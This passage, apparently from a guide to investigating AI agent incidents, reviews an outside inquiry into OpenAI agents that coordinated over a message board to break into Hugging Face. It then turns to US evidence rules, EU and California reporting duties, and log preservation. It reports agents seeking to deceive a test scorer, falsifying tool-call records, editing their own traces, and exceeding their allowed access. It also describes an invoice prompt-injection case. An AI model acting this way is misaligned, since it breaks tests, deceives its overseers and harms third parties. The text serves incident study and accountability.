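Twenty-three days passed between the alert of 27 June and the link to Hugging Face. The first responders recognised the unusual part of the evidence, which was the message board and the use of Artifactory to reach other systems. But the sweep came from a hacking test, where scanning for weaknesses may have looked like normal work, and this could explain the decision to let the run continue.

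OpenAI also admits that when it was repairing Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed and did not see why communication between agents mattered. The preserved storage would let investigators study the compromised server later, but it could not change a decision made by people who didn't know what the agents had been doing there.

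The repairs therefore dealt with the software flaw. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to JFrog, the developer of Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents that had been in training while the earlier board existed found another way to exchange messages through an Artifactory server. If the case file had listed communication between agents as a separate finding, someone could have checked whether the repairs stopped it.

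Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July described an attack by a swarm of agents but included no hostname, account name or file hash that OpenAI could search for. The next day OpenAI asked whether the intruders had taken its data, which a customer can find out without looking for its own agents in the evidence. If the two companies had exchanged technical identifiers then, they might have linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents two or three days sooner, although the break-in was already over.

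OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and it is still reviewing its procedures. The account of who knew what comes only from OpenAI, because the outside team's terms excluded the company's handling of the incident.

### Six days on site

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices on three visits, 29 to 31 July, 5 and 6 August, and 15 and 16 August. They had planned only the first, but OpenAI invited them back to clarify how it had selected the data and then to provide a fuller set. Each visit led to substantial revisions.

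The investigators had two main sources: a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries, from which they obtained over 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning text. From these they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", which is understandable because commands arriving through one outside machine don't show how many separate runs produced them.

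Hugging Face had inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found from the reasoning text that the agents seemed to care more about learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution. Either motive would lead an agent to download files about the test, so the command logs were consistent with both.

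Reasoning text is weak evidence by itself, but here it agreed with the messages the agents sent each other. By 10 July, most of those messages were about ways to trick the scorer. The agents wrote them to get help from other agents, not to explain themselves to an investigator. But both kinds of text came from the same models, and a replay would have been a better test. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run one on the internal research model that drove most of the attack because they had no access to it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

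### How reliable was the analysis?

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The analysis model was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It might share blind spots with the agents it was classifying, though nothing in the findings shows that this happened.

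Some of their figures depend heavily on how they defined a category. At least 20 per cent of agents had shown an interest in altering their own transcripts under a strict definition, and around 50 per cent had under looser ones. In another case, the classifier separated two kinds of message so poorly that they combined the two in their chart.

People also misread the evidence. Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent that had helped to organise hundreds of others. The search had already found every message containing the word, but they needed someone to explain what it meant, so a better classifier would not necessarily have caught the mistake.

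The times in the message data are reconstructed and may be slightly wrong. This hardly affects a chart of messages per hour, but it could matter for a finding that depends on which of two agents posted first, if their messages were only seconds apart. Many transcripts also lack a small part of the run's activity, and the main copy doesn't cover some minor message boards that the agents used. After the third visit, Wijk and colleagues were satisfied that they had the vast majority of the relevant communication and activity. Some experiments from the earlier visits used a smaller dataset, and they did not have time to repeat them all.

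### Objections to the terms

OpenAI, the company under investigation, set many of the conditions. It chose the period that the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed them to print 30 excerpts of raw reasoning text. Their private report to OpenAI had over 100, and they paraphrased some of the others in the public one. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of some passages in response.

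The exclusions are probably more serious than the redactions. The agreement left out how far the intruders had penetrated OpenAI's systems, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents used the board to attack anyone else. So there is no independent answer to whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents in June. The cut-off date also excludes the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

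METR partly concedes the point in a footnote, where Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh experience could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also depends on good relations with the companies. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless stand by their substantive conclusions, and they state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the text notes. They took no fee, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits, and they praise the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

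This is a reasonable defence of the findings within the agreed scope. OpenAI twice gave the team more data after the team pointed out gaps, which a company trying to hide the main facts would have had little reason to do. But the statement on redactions can't cover questions the team never investigated, and the admission about judgement calls is a good reason to give the report's tone less weight than its counts. Checking the counts would require the transcripts.

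The three accounts are also not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI's report draws on the work of Wijk and colleagues, who did not see the report before publication or verify its claims. Agreement between the accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between records that different organisations collected.

### Checking transcripts against other records

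The records are consistent on the broad course of events. The counts below come from noze, and the right-hand column from the message board and transcripts.

| Day | Actions recovered by Hugging Face | Evidence from OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | The board has over 50 agents within hours of its first message, on the evening of 8 July |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials |
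| 11 July | 7,677 | The rate of messages peaks, and most active agents join the attack |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many runs end at about the same time, early in the day |
| 13 July | 1,130 | The agents lose access to Hugging Face |

Both sets of records peak on 11 July, and the transcripts support Hugging Face's date for cutting off access. Activity fell on 12 July, and the transcripts show that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators the team had identified, had ended by that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. An investigator needs both sets of records to interpret the fall, because someone with only Hugging Face's counts would naturally credit the company's defences.

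Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsified tool-call records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their automatic search missed cases they found by other means. All the falsifications they saw were obvious tests, but they can't rule out more elaborate ones they didn't notice. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that an attacker of this kind "leaves behind evidence it partly invented".

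These were the transcripts OpenAI had collected, not just the agents' summaries of themselves. A recorded tool result was therefore only a claim until a system the agent did not control confirmed it. For example, if a transcript shows an upload to Hugging Face, the investigator can look for the same upload in Hugging Face's API log.

Logs recorded after the agents took over a machine cannot serve as confirmation. In this case, the affected machines include at least one Hugging Face server, OpenAI's Artifactory and the virtual machine hosting a test sandbox. HiddenLayer's copies of the public repositories are therefore useful, even though they cover less than nine hours.

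Nobody can check every entry in 1,300 long transcripts this way. The entries that matter are those a finding depends on, such as the first use of a stolen credential. A false result in the middle of an abandoned experiment would change very little. The number of agents in the attack is also fairly reliable, because it is based on messages and activity from hundreds of runs. Small falsifications in about 100 of them could not have produced it.

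### The artifacts behind each finding

| Finding | Deciding artifacts | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered Hugging Face and ran commands there | Platform logs matched with the agents' logs from the outside sandbox | Actions absent from the recovered logs, and payloads that nobody decoded |
| OpenAI operated the agents | Two credentials, a server's hostname and a storage account known to both companies | Identifiers in the first public notice, which could have allowed an earlier match |
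| About 700 agents joined the attack | The message-board copy and the transcripts | Traffic on other boards and small parts of many runs |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Reasoning text, supported by their messages | A replay on the internal research model |
| OpenAI had earlier warnings | Its alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the responders' findings | An outside review of why the runs continued |
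| Some transcripts contain false records | Signs of falsification within the transcripts | A systematic comparison with logs beyond the agents' control |
| The intruders accessed five customer datasets | Hugging Face's own reconstruction | Confirmation by the outside team, whose terms did not cover the extent of the compromise |

OpenAI stopped all use of the internal research model by 25 July and moved the affected versions to restricted storage, so the weights still exist. If it also kept the recorded contexts, an outside team may still be able to replay the point where an agent joined the attack, with and without the other agents' messages.

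## Reporting the findings to courts, regulators and the public

A report on the invoice incident may go to a court, a regulator and the unpaid supplier, and any of them may quote a single sentence from it. Each finding therefore has to make sense without the rest of the report and include the records and tests that support it.

### Writing a finding

Suppose the first draft contains this sentence:

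> A hacker's invoice tricked our AI assistant into paying a criminal's account.

No record identifies who wrote the sentence in the invoice or who owns the account. The agent log doesn't contain the payment either, so the assistant may not have made it. A version that the evidence supports is longer and less dramatic:

> At 10:42:07 UTC on 14 September 2026, the assistant changed supplier S-2207's account number to the one in the invoice's notes field. In replays of the recorded context, it requested this change in 34 of 50 runs with the original sentence and in 2 of 50 with a neutral sentence in its place. The evidence does not show who wrote the sentence or which program sent the payment at 10:42:51.

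The investigator can keep the details behind each claim in a table. The middle column assumes that someone has now searched the mail and phone logs, which nobody had done when the timeline was first drawn up.

| | Account change | Supplier check | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence in the invoice caused the change | The assistant checked the new account with the supplier | The assistant sent the payment |
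| Records | Invoice file, `call_87`, `call_88`, database log | Closing message, mail and phone logs | Payment log, agent log |
| Evidence version | Set 3, 2 October, with its list of hashes | Set 3 | Set 3 |
| Test | 50 replays with each sentence | Search of both logs, after test messages showed that they record the assistant's contacts | None until the payment system's connection log arrives |
| Error rate | Difference of 64 points, 95% interval 47 to 76 | Not measured | Not measured |
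| Status | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved |

If the connection log arrives next week, it goes into set 4 and the payment finding may change. The old version of the finding should stay in the file, because someone may already have acted on it.

An error rate has to be measured on the step that produced the finding. For example, a vendor's error rate for its prompt-attack classifier doesn't apply to the replay, and writing "not measured" is better than using a figure from another step. Calling a finding "supported" doesn't mean it has been proved, which is for the judge or jury to decide. In US courts, a civil case usually requires showing that a fact is more likely than not, while a criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

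### Authenticating logs and copies

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an item of evidence in a US federal court must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. For machine records, the party can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result.

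Authenticating electronic evidence often used to require a witness. Since 1 December 2017, two rules have let a qualified person sign a certificate instead, as the Colorado Judicial Branch explains. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as an agent audit log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, such as the forensic copy of the harness's disk.

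According to the drafters' notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the person signing the second certificate normally states that she checked the hash of the copy and that it was identical to the hash of the original. She would rely on the SHA-256 hashes from the first hours of the investigation. The certificate must contain everything a live witness would have had to say, and the other side must get fair notice because it may need to hire its own forensic expert.

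A certificate establishes only that a record is authentic. In an example from U.S. Courts, a party certifies a spreadsheet as the output of a certain computer, and the opponent can still object that the figures are unreliable. Likewise, a certified copy of a harness log reproduces exactly what the harness wrote, so anything the harness failed to record is also missing from the copy.

An agent's public traces need particular care because the agent may be able to edit them. An article on Mondaq describes an incident, disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August 2026, in which a human reviewer challenged an agent's code and the agent then edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. A copy of the page made the next day could be authentic and still omit what the agent first posted. The platform's edit history would be much better evidence.

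The opponent can also object that a record is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. This objection should fail for the sentence in the invoice, because the company offers it to show what the assistant read, not to prove that the supplier changed banks. An employee's message in the same log, saying that she had phoned the supplier, is hearsay if the company offers it to prove that she made the call. The message would then need a hearsay exception, such as the one for regularly kept business records, and a Rule 902 certificate doesn't provide one.

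### Experts, replays and AI-assisted analysis

Someone then has to explain what the records mean, and Rule 702 governs that testimony if it depends on expertise. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces the text in force in federal courts since December 2023. The party offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
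- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges also use the criteria from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, which include whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is. A hash comparison easily meets these criteria, but it will be harder to show that a backdoor scanner does if researchers have tried it only on a few dozen models with backdoors they planted themselves.

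The other side's expert can test a replay result by repeating it, but will probably get a different count. If the assistant makes the change in about 68 per cent of runs, a second set of 50 could produce anything from 25 to 43 harmful runs. The first report should include this range, or an honest repetition that finds 28 harmful runs will look like a refutation. It should also give the number of runs planned in advance and the result of every run. An investigator who kept replaying until the assistant misbehaved, then showed the court only that transcript, would have proved only that the behaviour is possible.

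If the provider has retired the model, the opposing expert can't repeat the test. The raw replies then have to be available for inspection, and the judge may still give the result less weight or exclude it.

AI-assisted analysis adds another source of error that the expert needs to explain. If a language model found a record and a person or script confirmed it, the expert can testify about the record, and the model's reading hardly matters. The model's reading matters much more when the finding is a count of model judgements, as in METR's work on the Hugging Face transcripts. The expert then needs a hand-checked sample, the definitions given to the model and an estimate of what the model missed.

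The other side may ask for the prompts too. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Connecticut case, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which an expert used an AI tool to narrow down the defendants' documents. A magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the expert's prompts because choosing the documents was part of her method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

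In a Texas case about a factory explosion, an engineer hired by 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30 per cent of the fault. Scarinci Hollenbeck treats this as a warning about AI use, though nobody can tell how much the prompts affected the verdict. An investigator can avoid the problem by asking neutral questions, such as "list every record that contains this account number", and saving them all.

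### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but AI output can reach a court without one. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. In the invoice case, an office manager might testify that the company's log-reading software had found a prompt injection, without knowing how the software works.

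The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025 applied the four conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted simple scientific instruments. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints that version.

Many commenters found the term too broad. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice argued that the rule could make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others objected that poorer litigants couldn't afford the necessary experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and others thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

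In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action for now and redrafted the rule. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A judge could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

The redraft has made little progress since then. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that panellists at a meeting on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) had already reported that no version could take effect for more than three years.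 Rule 707 is therefore not law, and courts have to rely on the existing rules.

The redraft would probably treat artifacts in an AI investigation differently depending on what they are offered to prove. A tool call offered to show that the assistant changed an account isn't an opinion, so the rule shouldn't apply even though an AI system produced the call. A classifier's "prompt attack" label is an opinion if the company offers it to prove that the invoice was an attack, but it is closer to an ordinary record if the company offers it only to explain why the software blocked a message.

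The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin still looks to hearsay law for a solution, as the title of his article, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, indicates.

### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has the most detailed logging duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

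| Article | Who has the duty | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | The same, for logs under its control |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

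Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The reporting deadline falls to ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Resetting an agent's memory first, to see whether the problem goes away, could break this rule.

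Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the other three, but it also concerns only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

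Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to record the events needed to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A provider could arguably comply without storing the context of each reply. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is meant to supply more detail. In 2025 it reached the draft stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment, so a company that wants to follow it should check which text is current.

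An assistant that processes invoices would probably not be high-risk, so none of these articles would oblige the company to keep its logs.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to the small number of large companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

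The definition is narrow. Stealing or tampering with model weights, or losing control of a model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It would therefore be hard to say whether the law applied to an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, which had no reported injuries. The act also doesn't specify which logs a developer must keep.

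Ordinary breach laws leave gaps as well. According to Legal 500, US notification statutes generally apply only when someone acquires personal information, such as social security numbers. Poisoning a model may harm thousands of people without exposing any personal records. The chatbot that asked customers for their card details is an easier case, because it may well have caused a personal data breach. If so, the company would normally have 72 hours to notify the authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

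### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

Keeping logs for investigators can conflict with promises to delete the logs. This conflict became public in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI in New York. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that the model reproduced their articles, and feared that OpenAI was deleting relevant conversations.

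On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate, until further notice, all output log data it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. It affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, though OpenAI told its enterprise and zero-retention customers that they were unaffected.

OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices and its own privacy commitments, and that complying would take considerable engineering work. It also disputed that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June.

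The parties later agreed on a narrower arrangement, which Judge Wang approved on 9 October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations deleted after 26 September, except those from accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep what it had already saved. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

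For more than four months, a "deleted" conversation could remain on OpenAI's servers because of a lawsuit that didn't involve its author. The publishers' concern was reasonable, since nobody can sample deleted logs. But the eventual agreement suggests that they could manage with much less than all of the logs.

A company investigating its own incident can start with the narrower approach and suspend deletion only for the affected agent, accounts and dates. It can also write down the reason, restrict access and set a date to review the decision. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to establish or defend legal claims, which could cover the records of the invoice payment. Keeping every employee's conversations with the assistant would be much harder to justify on those grounds.

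### How much companies disclose

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. As of 30 October, the ledger had 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
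|---|---|
| Median time from the agent's first action to disclosure | 70 days |
| Incidents with the root cause fully disclosed | 24% |
| Incidents with the exact model and version | 12% |

Twelve per cent of this ledger is about seven incidents. Without the exact version, outsiders can't attempt a replay or tell whether they use the same model. Manifold also calculated that companies had not fully disclosed 92 per cent of the "core details" of the agents' setups, such as system prompts and reasoning settings.

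Manifold, which benefits if customers worry about agents, decided which details count as core. The ledger also omits unreported incidents, so it can't show how often companies don't disclose them. The 70 days run from the agent's first action, so they include any time before the company noticed. Even so, an outside victim who learns of an incident on day 70 may find that the provider has already deleted the prompts and replies.

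Hugging Face's first notice came within a week but lacked the identifiers that OpenAI needed. A short early notice that includes a few hashes, account names or server addresses can be more useful to other victims than a polished report two months later.

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, though he accepted that a company may need time to fix the weakness. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti suggested CVE notices as an imperfect model and would often warn the software's users before the public. For an AI incident, such a notice should at least add the exact model, the harness version and the status of each finding. "Cause unresolved" is an acceptable status, and better than a guess the company has to withdraw later.

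### Getting evidence from a provider by contract

A customer that rents its model may have no right to the provider's records beyond what the contract gives it. Legal 500 advises companies to check whether their contracts cover model integrity, supply-chain compromises and cooperation after an incident. In practice, the useful terms would be:

- **Preservation.** The provider stops deleting the relevant prompts, replies and classifier results within a day of a written request.
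- **Delivery.** It hands over the original records with request identifiers and hashes by a fixed date.
- **Model identity.** It confirms which version answered each request, and keeps retired versions available for replay for a set period.
- **Certification.** A qualified employee signs the certificates that a court needs under Rule 902.
- **Warning.** It tells the customer about incidents that affected the customer's data or model, with identifiers to search for.

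A provider may reasonably refuse to hand over its weights or other customers' data. An independent expert could examine them under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement also specifies who chooses the scope of the examination and who can edit the report.

Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, and no customer can recover text that the provider never stored, whatever the contract. But they can find out in advance which records they would lack. Mondaq suggests trying to establish, from the records of one important agent workflow alone, what instructions the agent received, which model and credentials it used, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval. The customer should also check which of those records someone could edit and which would still exist after 90 days.
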